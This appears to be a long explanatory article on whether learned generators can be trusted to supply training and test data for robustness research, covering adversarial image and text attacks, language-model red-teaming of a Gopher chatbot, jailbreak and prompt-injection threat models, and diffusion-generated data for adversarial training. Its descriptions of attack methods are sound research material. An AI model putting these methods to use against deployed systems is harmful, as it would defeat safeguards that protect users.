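# Can learned generators be trusted as sources of training and evaluation data for robustness research?

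## What is a learned generator, and why might its data mislead?

Robustness research studies whether a machine learning model keeps giving correct or permitted output when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Researchers used to collect training and test examples from people, or make them with fixed rules such as misspelling a word. Increasingly, they use learned generators, which are trained models that produce data. A diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step from a random start, can supply extra training images. A language model can write hostile prompts, test questions or scenarios in which another model has to act.

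A generator's output only approximates the inputs that a model will receive in deployment. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on what researchers use it for.

### Attacks, and how researchers count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made to cause a wrong or forbidden output while its correct answer stays clear. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image classifier called GoogLeNet and computed, for every pixel, which direction of change would raise the classifier's error. They then moved every pixel in that direction by a tiny amount ε, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. Nobody could see the difference, but GoogLeNet now answered "gibbon", the label that a caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs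 and Text* (2019) gives for the altered picture. In symbols, the change is

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where J is the training loss of a model with parameters θ on image x with correct answer y. The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues offer is simple addition. If part of the network sums n inputs with weights of average size m, the change shifts that sum by εmn, and for an image n is very large.

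Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so text attacks have to swap whole words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a program called TextFooler that does this. It ranks the words in a text by how much removing each one changes the target model's score, then replaces the influential words with near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. One film review complained of characters in "contrived situations" who were "totally" estranged from reality. When TextFooler changed these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully", a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative reversed its label. Across the whole set of reviews, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 3.1%.

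Neither result means much without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may change, know and query. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the model's internals and may shift every pixel by at most ε. Jin and colleagues assumed one who sees only predictions and confidence scores and must keep the new sentence close in meaning to the old one. For jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a language model give output that its rules forbid), *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes attackers who see a model's parameters from those who see only its replies, and it excludes any attacker who can retrain the model. Prompt injection is text planted in material that a language model reads, meant to make it follow the attacker's instructions. For these attacks, the threat model must also specify where the attacker may place the text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace,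 Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. In the version that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made standard, the trainer replaces each input with an attacked copy and then trains as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on both clean and attacked images, giving them equal weight. On handwritten digits, their network's error on attacked images dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%.

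Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, on which the target fails. (Robust accuracy, the defender's counterpart, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack.) Counting attacks and counting tasks can give very different rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got 392 tries at each forbidden request and its rival got one. If a single try works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 tries works about 98% of the time, so repeated tries alone can produce a very high score. The count can differ even between two accounts of the same system. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a task as broken if at least one attack on it works, while OpenAI's announcement of the same work averages over all attempts.

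### Generators of ordinary data, of attacks and of tests

Some generators make ordinary data that resembles the real data. For example, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, drew extra training images from diffusion models. These images are not adversarial. Any attack comes later, when the researchers apply adversarial training to the enlarged set.

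An attack generator is a learned generator whose outputs are meant to make another model fail. An early one for images is AdvGAN, from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. A network G takes an image x and outputs a small change G(x). The altered image x + G(x) then goes to the target classifier and also to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered images from real ones. Training adjusts G to reduce

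$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}$$

Here L_adv is low when the target gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, L_GAN is low when the discriminator cannot detect the alteration, and L_hinge penalises changes above a set size. The weights α and β set how much L_GAN and L_hinge count. After training, G turns any image into an attack in one pass and needs no further access to the target.

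*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is the counterpart for text. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its failures, and in this paper a language model does the attacking. The target was a chatbot running on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. A second copy of Gopher wrote opening questions, the chatbot replied, and a smaller Gopher model judged whether the reply was offensive. In the simplest version, the question-writer had no special training, only a prompt asking for a list of questions. In the most aggressive version, reinforcement learning rewarded it for every question that drew an offensive reply.

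Other generators write tests, which are questions, answer keys or scenarios that researchers use to score a model without trying to make it fail. Perez and colleagues came close to this when they used generated questions to find groups of people whom the chatbot discussed more offensively than others. They were comparing averages, which depend on the questions included.

Older methods such as TextFooler search for an attack on each input separately. Against BERT, a widely used language model, that search took an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. A generator does most of this work in a single training run. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN makes 1,000 attacks in under 0.01 seconds, against more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image individually. This comparison somewhat overstates AdvGAN's advantage,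 because it omits the time needed to train the generator and because the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only 0.06 seconds for the same 1,000 images. TextFooler also does some checking as it searches, since it tries every candidate on the target and rejects those that drift too far in meaning, whereas someone has to check a generator's output afterwards.

Researchers accept this because human-written data is slow and expensive to collect. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions and compared them with a collection of 2,598 written by paid human adversaries. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces a current attack generator, likewise argues that human red-teamers cannot supply the volume and diversity of attacks that training needs.

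Learned generators are more reliable as a source of large amounts of data than of varied data. When Perez and colleagues trained a generator with their strongest setting of reinforcement learning, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it kept producing one kind of question that worked.

### What happens when the mix is wrong

Let P be the real distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs occur in use and how often, and let Q be the distribution that the generator produces. The failure rate R_P(f) is the probability that a model f fails on an input drawn from P, and R_Q(f) is the same for Q. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly treat attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that has no definite value until someone states a distribution over the attacker's goals. They find that red-teaming work rarely includes such a statement.

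For a fixed model, the two failure rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q:

$$|R_P(f) - R_Q(f)| \le TV(P, Q)$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference, over all possible sets of inputs, between the share of real inputs that fall in the set and the share of generated inputs that do. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The inequality follows because the inputs on which f fails are one such set. It assumes the same standard of failure for real and generated inputs, so wrong labels can push the measured gap above this bound.

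A small example shows how much damage can occur within the bound. Suppose attacks come in two types, and generated attacks of each type are exactly like real ones. But 80% of generated attacks are type 1, compared with 20% of real attacks.

| | Fails on type 1 | Fails on type 2 | Failure rate on generated attacks | Failure rate on real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
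| Model B | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Model A's failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% on generated attacks and 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25% on real ones. Model B's is 15% on both, because it doesn't depend on the mix of attack types. A developer who chose between them using generated attacks would pick A, which would then fail two-thirds more often than B on real attacks. The ranking flips when type 1 makes up 60% of attacks, so the generator can produce the wrong ranking without being wildly off about the mix.

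The total variation distance here is 0.6, so the gap could be as large as 60 percentage points. Model A's actual gap is 15 points, because its two failure rates differ by only 25 points and 0.6 × 25 = 15. The guarantee is weaker for rankings, because the difference between two models' failure rates can change by up to twice the total variation distance.

Collecting more generated data does not fix these problems. In the simplest version of the Perez experiment, 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply, with a sampling error of only about 0.03 percentage points. Yet the generator with the strongest reinforcement learning got offensive replies from the same chatbot more than 40% of the time. By the inequality, a gap that large means the two generators are at least 0.36 apart in total variation. Neither figure measures the chatbot's failure rate with its users. Perez and colleagues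 acknowledge this limit, writing that a clean result is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

For images, researchers mostly can't use the measured total variation (TV) distance between generated and real data as a certificate. Sehwag and colleagues found that even a four-layer network could tell generated images from real ones with nearly 100% accuracy. The best possible accuracy on an even mix of the two is (1 + TV)/2, so TV must be close to 1, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Sehwag and colleagues instead prove a different bound, which concerns the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. It uses a Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which one would have to alter the generated images to turn them into the real collection. This distance can stay small when the generated images differ only slightly from real ones.

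Where inputs fall into known types, a more practical remedy is to report the failure rate for each type and weight it by that type's real share, as in the last column of the table. This requires knowing the real shares, which researchers often don't. The generator must also produce at least some inputs of every type, since reweighting can't correct for a missing type.

### Four conditions for trust

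Generated data can stand in for real inputs and attackers when the labels are correct, the mix of examples is realistic, the attacks are strong enough to expose the models' failures, and the generator is independent of the models under test.

Even a small change to an input can make its label wrong. An attack on an existing input normally keeps that input's label, on the assumption that the change was too small to matter. Jin and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people to classify original and attacked texts. The labels agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% of the time for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one of their examples, "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", which may no longer follow from a description of a kid.

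With jailbreaks, the label comes from a judge, usually another model, that classifies the reply as harmful or harmless. A judge can make the comparison between two systems unfair even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each truly fail on half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It catches 76% of the first system's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, which gives a measured failure rate of 46%. For the second system, it catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

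Model A and model B lacked a realistic mix. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a generator inherits biases from its training text and will favour some topics over others. They generate hundreds of thousands of questions so that rare topics at least appear, which helps with finding failures but doesn't change the proportions of topics.

A weak attack makes any model look robust. Xiao and colleagues tested a published digit classifier, trained to resist attacks, against several attack methods. It kept 95.23% accuracy against the one-step gradient attack and 88.93% against AdvGAN. Each figure is only an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy under that threat model, because a better attack could lower it. Making an attack stronger can also make it less realistic. The reinforcement learning that raised the offensive-reply rate above 40% also filled the questions with the word "invisible".

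It matters whether a generator is independent of the model it tests, because attacks built against one model fool that model more often than others. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a gradient attack rather than a learned generator. Their ordinary digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of attacks computed from itself, but only 40.9% of attacks computed from an adversarially trained version. A comparison of the two classifiers would therefore depend heavily on which one was used to compute the attacks. Lack of independence can also hide failures. In the Perez experiment, the question-writer, the chatbot and the judge were all Gopher models. If Gopher's training text covered some subject badly, the writer might seldom ask about it and the judge might misread the replies. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that such biases limit both the writer and the judge, but their experiment does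 not measure how many failures were missed.

### Why training can tolerate errors that measurement cannot

A researcher who trains a model on generated data can then test it on held-out data, which is real data kept out of training. If the generated examples were bad, the test will show that the model has not improved. But when the generated examples are themselves the test, there is no later test to reveal that they are bad.

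If one in ten generated labels is wrong at random, the right label still greatly outnumbers the wrong ones for each kind of input, so a model that learns the most common label learns the correct one. But a perfect model tested on the same examples would score only 90%.

Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's attacks, with their imperfect labels, to BERT's training set. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on the sentence task, so training on the attacks helped despite the bad labels. But people's labels for original and attacked reviews disagreed 8% of the time, which is about the size of the seven-point gain on reviews. A seven-point difference between two models tested on those attacks would therefore be hard to trust, even allowing that some of the disagreement comes from people wavering over close calls.

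The mix also matters less in training. A training set needs enough of each type of input to learn from, but the proportions need not be right. The mix of 80% type 1 attacks that wrongly put model A ahead of model B would still include plenty of type 2 attacks to train on if the set were large. Goodfellow and colleagues say their attacked images are "unlikely to occur naturally", but training on them still cut the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

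This tolerance has limits. If the generator gets every example of some type wrong, the model will learn the wrong answer for that type, and if a type never appears, the model may learn nothing about it. Weak examples can also fail to help. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on random pixel noise of the same maximum size as their attacks, the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images, depending on the kind of noise.

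Held-out test data must also come from a source other than the generator. Jin and colleagues measured their gain with TextFooler, the same program that had supplied the training attacks. The model did become more robust to TextFooler's word swaps, but this improvement may or may not extend to other kinds of attack.

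## Does generated ordinary data make image classifiers more robust?

Training on generated images makes classifiers of small images much more robust. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of thumbnail photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Between 2021 and 2024, without using photographs from outside the dataset, researchers who trained on generated images raised the best robust accuracy from about 57% to about 74%. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, the early gains were under one percentage point. Classifiers trained only on generated images, without adversarial training, resist attacks less well than classifiers trained on photographs.

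### From 50,000 photographs to millions of training images

Adversarial training needs more images than ordinary training. With only the 50,000 original images, a classifier begins to memorise them, and its robust accuracy on test images peaks early, then falls. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports one training run in which robust accuracy peaked at 54.4% about a quarter of the way through and fell to 45.3% by the end.

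Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, made up the shortage with a generator. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a generator on the 50,000 training images, and train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the same images.
2. Draw a million or more new images from the generator.
3. Label each new image with the ordinary classifier.
4. Run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images.
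5. Attack the 10,000 real test images with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and count how many the new classifier still gets right.

The adversarial training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta),\, g(x))\Big]$$

where f is the classifier in training, L is its loss, δ is the attacker's change, y is the recorded label of a real image, and g(x) is the ordinary classifier's label for a generated one. The weight α sets how much the real images count. In most of this work δ may move each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, written ε = 8/255.

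Wang and colleagues changed the labelling and added a filter. Their generator takes a class as input, and that class becomes the image's label. They generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest, which left one million. They did not filter larger sets. Each pass of training still covered 50,000 images, 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so the classifier trained on more varied images without more training steps per pass.

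Only the training images are generated here, so step 5 also tests the generator on held-out data.

### How close do generated images have to be?

The Wasserstein bound of Sehwag and colleagues gives a partial answer. For a classifier h and a collection D of labelled images, let Rob(h, D) be the average distance from an image to the nearest image that h puts in a wrong class. If the real collection D and the generated collection D̃ contain each class in the same proportions, then

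$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. For each class, this is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing generated images with real ones, and the result is then averaged over the classes. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a generated cat lies 3 units from the nearest image that h misclassifies and 1 unit from the real cat it is paired with, the real cat must lie between 2 and 4 units from its own nearest misclassified image. Wrong labels make the bound looser because a generated dog labeled "cat" must be paired with a real cat.

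The bound concerns an average distance, whereas leaderboards report robust accuracy at one fixed ε. If every generated image were just over 8/255 from its nearest misclassified input and every real image just under, the two average distances would be nearly equal, but robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 would be 100% on generated images and 0% on real ones. The distance is also hard to estimate from samples.

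Sehwag and colleagues therefore propose a substitute called ARC. Because unaltered generated images are so easy to spot, they let an adversary alter each image by up to ε before the discriminator sees it. If tiny alterations reduce even the best discriminator to guessing, the two collections lie close together. With R(ε) as the best accuracy that any discriminator can keep under alterations of size ε,

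$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \left(R(\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d\varepsilon$$

The researchers tested ARC by adversarially training a separate classifier on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images added, and attacking it on the real test set. Images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, gave the highest robust accuracy, 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for the same network trained on the real training images. StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, gave 45.0%, and the worst generator gave 32.4%. Ranking the seven generators by ARC, from 0.06 for DDPM to 1.55 for the worst, gave the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy.

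The test covered only seven generators on one dataset. Sehwag and colleagues prove that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, so a high ARC shows that the collections are far apart, but a low ARC does not show that they are close. Computing ARC also requires adversarially training a discriminator at each size of alteration. A researcher who already has a labelled real test set may find it simpler to train a classifier on the generated images and test it on that set.

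Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual quality score for generated images, did worse. It compares the overall statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of a pretrained network, and lower is better. FID ranked StyleGAN above DDPM. Gowal and colleagues found the same reversal with StyleGAN2, which had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15) but gave lower robust accuracy (58.2% against 60.7%).

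Gowal and colleagues looked for a reason by finding each generated image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. With DDPM, 29.3% of images were closest to a training image, 29.2% to a test image and 41.5% to another generated image. With BigGAN, a weaker generator, 70% were closest to another generated image, so its images either repeated one another or lay far from real photographs. The near-equal shares for training and test images suggest that DDPM was not just copying its training set, although Gowal and colleagues warn that their feature distance is inaccurate.

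Even very crude images helped a little. For each class, Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 random images from it, which look like coloured blurs. Training on a mixture of 80% real images and 20% blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, while repeated runs without the blurs varied by about 0.39 points. The paper's theory makes this less surprising. For a classifier of unlimited capacity, it is enough that the labels are right, that every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing, and that no generated image within attack range of a realistic one has a conflicting label. The generator doesn't have to produce images in their real proportions. For a classifier of limited size, however, the guarantee requires the generated distribution to match the real one.

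Wrong labels also did limited damage. Gowal and colleagues usually labelled the generated images with a classifier that was 95.7% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. With one that was only 74.5% accurate, robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.2%, still well above the 54.4% that the same network reached without generated images. This is probably a harder test than random label errors, since a poor classifier tends to confuse the same pairs of classes.

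### Scores since 2021

The table shows how the best CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 improved. The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Work | Generated images | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result without outside photographs | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
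| Sehwag and colleagues | 10 million | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | up to 500 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The rows differ in network size and training length as well as in images, so the whole 16.6-point rise can't be credited to the generators. Comparing results on the same network is fairer. One widely used network scores about 54.4% without generated images, 60.7% with a million from DDPM, and 63.4% with a million from EDM, the newer diffusion model that Wang and colleagues used. Gowal and colleagues also reached 63.4% with this network, but they needed 100 million DDPM images and five times as many training passes.

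Wang and colleagues then varied the quality of EDM's images by changing the number of denoising steps. Increasing the steps from 5 to 20 lowered FID from 35.5 to 1.8 and raised robust accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%. FID is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing the settings of a single generator, even though it misranks generators of different kinds.

Generated images also improve robustness on other sets of small images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy without outside photographs was 30.0% with no generated images. Gowal and colleagues used generated images to raise it to 33.5%, and Wang and colleagues raised it to 42.7%. On photographs of house numbers, generated images raised the best figure from 56.8% to 64.0%. They also help when the limit is on the total size of the change (its Euclidean length, at most 128/255) instead of the change to each colour value.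 Under that threat model, the best CIFAR-10 figure rose from 74.5% to 84.9%.

Generated data has helped less on ImageNet. With five million generated images, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3% at ε = 4/255. Sehwag and colleagues, using downsized ImageNet images at ε = 2/255, raised it from 28.1% to 28.4%, a gain small enough to be noise. This may be partly because ImageNet already has about 1.2 million training images, so five million generated ones multiply the set by only about five, whereas one million multiply CIFAR-10's training set by about twenty.

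In February 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin still called Wang's version of the procedure the state of the art, and built on it in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They note that competitive models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based mainly on AutoAttack, rely on adversarial training because the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying.

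Their own contribution is to use the diffusion model's internal activations as well as its images. During adversarial training, they train the classifier to make its features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the original with a little noise added. They report gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including ImageNet runs with four million generated images at ε = 4/255. A simple classifier on top of the activations withstood small changes better than an ordinary network did, but it still needed adversarial training to compete.

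### Where more and better images stop helping

To find out how much further this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million images each, at seven levels of image quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on test images. One of these can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{p}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{q}$$

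where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither affects the last term, which sets a floor that depends on the generator. The formula predicted results well for two quality levels that they had left out of the fitting. It fitted poorly once they included the worst images, with an FID of 35.5, so they also built a more complicated formula, which led to similar conclusions.

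The formulas showed that the earlier record-holder was too large for its training budget, and a network with under a third as many parameters beat it by about one percentage point with the same amount of computation. Another network from the same paper, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, also above the earlier record. So a classifier doesn't need real images in its own training if the generator is good enough, though the generator had learned from real ones.

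The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their largest runs used on the order of 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates the fitted curve about a billionfold and is correspondingly uncertain.

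To look for a cause, the research team took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong and had three team members and GPT-4 classify each one. Assuming people would be right about all 7,371 images the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, an attacked picture of a horse could look like some other animal.

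Using real test photographs doesn't guarantee correct test labels, because the attack can change what a picture shows. How often this happens is less certain, because there were only three raters, all from the research team, and the attack was built to fool a network rather than people. Dropping the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, but the raters examined only images that the network had failed on, so the correction could not have lowered its accuracy.

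### Classifiers that learn only from generated images

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) report a seemingly opposite result. They tested classifiers that other researchers had trained entirely on images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. They used real ImageNet images for the test and attacked them with a 20-step gradient search that could change each colour value by at most 1/255.

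| Network | Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million photographs | 80.1% | 16.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million photographs | 76.8% | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

Probably the most important difference is that these classifiers had ordinary training, with no attacks in it, whereas every CIFAR-10 result above used adversarial training. Ordinary training gives little protection whatever the images are, and even the photograph-trained networks in the table lost nearly three-quarters of their accuracy or more. Singh and colleagues measured how much robustness the images provide without adversarial training, not whether generated images make adversarial training work better.

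Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% without any real images, so the lack of them can't be the whole explanation. But their generators had been trained on CIFAR-10's training set, so they produced images like those in the test set. Stable Diffusion had been trained on images from the web and worked from short prompts, some just a class name. Its images match ImageNet much less well, as the 42.9% accuracy on clean images shows. Adversarial training on Stable Diffusion images alone would help show whether this mismatch or the ordinary training did more harm.

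The training method also matters in Singh and colleagues' comparison. One network trained on photographs by filling in hidden patches kept only 2.0% of its accuracy under attack, less than the ResNet50 trained on generated images. The gap between training on photographs and training on generated images was narrower for a network that learned general features from 600 million generated images before a final layer learned the classes from real ones. It kept 7.7%, against 11.9% for a comparable network trained on photographs.

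Adding more generated images did little to close the gap. Increasing the training set from one million to 16 million images raised the share of accuracy kept under a one-step attack from 14% to 17%. Richer prompts improved accuracy on clean images but barely changed that share. Mixing in photographs worked better. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, kept 4% of its accuracy under the one-step attack when trained on 371 million generated images. It kept 12% when trained on a set of the same size that mixed real and generated images, the same as with an all-real set.

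### Would the generator's own training images do better?

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compares training on images from Stable Diffusion with training directly on the photographs that Stable Diffusion learned from. For each of five recognition tasks, the researchers built one training set by prompting Stable Diffusion for the relevant classes and another by searching for those classes in LAION-2B, the web collection Stable Diffusion was trained on. They filtered both sets the same way and used each to adapt the same pretrained CLIP model.

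The retrieved photographs matched or beat the generated images on every task. The largest gap was in identifying aircraft models, where adding 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while adding the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. On ImageNet, generated images sometimes lowered accuracy. Geng and colleagues attribute the generated images' weaker performance partly to blur and other artefacts and partly to wrong details, which matter a great deal when telling one airliner from another. They did not measure accuracy under attack, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training.

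Geng and colleagues also point to the data processing inequality, under which a generator's output can't contain more information about the world than its training data did. On CIFAR-10, though, classifiers do better with a million DDPM images than with the 50,000 photographs DDPM was trained on. The two findings are compatible because Geng and colleagues compared equal numbers of images in a setting where suitable photographs were plentiful. On CIFAR-10 there are no more photographs to add, and a classifier trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 starts to memorise them. The generator adds no new information, but it turns what it learned into examples that the classifier hasn't memorised.

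Generated images have even outperformed extra photographs in robust training. Sehwag and colleagues measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which a mathematical guarantee rules out any successful attack of a given size. They reached 66.2% with ten million generated images, compared with 63.8% for an earlier method that used 500,000 additional photographs. The generated set was twenty times as large, so the improvement reflects the ease of producing many images more than the value of each one.

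A generator's web training data may also have included test images, since ImageNet and LAION-2B both took their pictures from the web. Geng and colleagues removed copies of test images from the photographs they retrieved, but this couldn't remove anything Stable Diffusion had already learned from such copies. A leak would favour the generated images, so it can't explain why they did poorly in this comparison or in the tests of Singh and colleagues.

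A generator's extra training data is a bigger concern when the generated images improve robustness. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet's training images, and to 31.3% with one trained on ImageNet. The second generator was trained on many more photographs, which may have included some of the test images. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem, because those generators were trained only on the 50,000 training images.

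## Do generated attacks have the labels they are given?

Generated attacks usually have the labels they are given, but wrong labels are common enough to distort comparisons between models. When people checked images generated to fool digit classifiers, they disagreed with the intended label about one time in eight. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between a good model and a bad one, and can reverse their ranking if they affect one model more than the other. Researchers can correct much of this distortion by having people check a random sample.

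### Why wrong labels are likely

A slightly altered photograph keeps the original's label, but an image generated from scratch has no original to take a label from. Its recorded label is the class the generator was meant to draw, and the easiest way to make a good classifier disagree with that label is to draw something else. For example, a generator meant to draw a 3 that the classifier reads as an 8 can succeed by drawing an 8. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the classifier predicts the attacker's chosen wrong class and people still see the intended class.

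Labels can be wrong even when nobody has trained the generator to attack. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class in 1% of its images, and a classifier correctly recognises what an image shows 99% of the time. Out of 10,000 images, the classifier will misclassify about 99 that match their labels. It will also disagree with the label on about 99 that show another class, but there the classifier is right. Half of its apparent failures are therefore bad labels. This share rises with the classifier's accuracy, to about 91% for one that is right 99.9% of the time, so an apparent failure by a better classifier is weaker evidence of a real mistake.

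### What people saw in generated images and texts

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, built a safeguard into their attack. Their generator g takes a class y and a list of random numbers z, and returns an image. To make an image of class y that the target classifier f reads as class t, they search for the z that minimises

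$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

The first term is low when f is confident of the wrong answer. The middle term keeps z near a random starting point so that the images vary. The last term is low when a second classifier, c, is confident that the image shows the intended class. The λs are weights. The last term safeguards the labels only if f and c make different mistakes. Song and colleagues expected this to be roughly true, but instead of relying on it, they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the images.

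The main test used 1,000 generated images of each digit against each of two published classifiers, and every image fooled its target. Five workers labelled each image by majority vote, with the option of saying that it showed no digit. On ordinary handwritten digits, the same procedure matched the recorded label 99.6% of the time, so careless workers can explain little of any disagreement. On the generated attacks, the majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. Agreement was much lower for the digit 1. People saw a 1 in only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to show one, whereas agreement was above 80% for every other digit.

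Without the human check, the measured attack success rate would have been 100%. Song and colleagues also used the workers' votes to remove invalid images before testing the rest on other classifiers. They chose digits and faces partly because they are easier to label than CIFAR-10 images, so agreement could well be lower on harder images.

Agreement with the intended label can also be much higher. For *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), three workers labelled each of 4,800 generated attack images, which covered twelve kinds of scene and object. Their majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of the images. Agreement was highest, at 99.7%, for a type of attack that left the image close to the original.

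Even limited changes to a text can make its label wrong. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the recorded label to 88.78% of the original texts but only 71.86% of the attacked ones. For two of the nine attack methods, they agreed with the label only 50% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. All nine methods swap words in an existing text. A generator that writes text from scratch is even less constrained to keep the label correct.

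Training data can have the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image that, after the fairly weak attack they used during training, looked to people like either a dog or a horse.

### Answer keys that a model wrote

The label on a generated test question is its answer key. In 2022, Perez and other researchers at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a separate project from the red-teaming of Gopher. One of its datasets has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as a model's inclination to seek power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. For the rest, a language model wrote the question, a separate call to a language model labelled the answer that would show the behaviour, and crowdworkers spot-checked the results.

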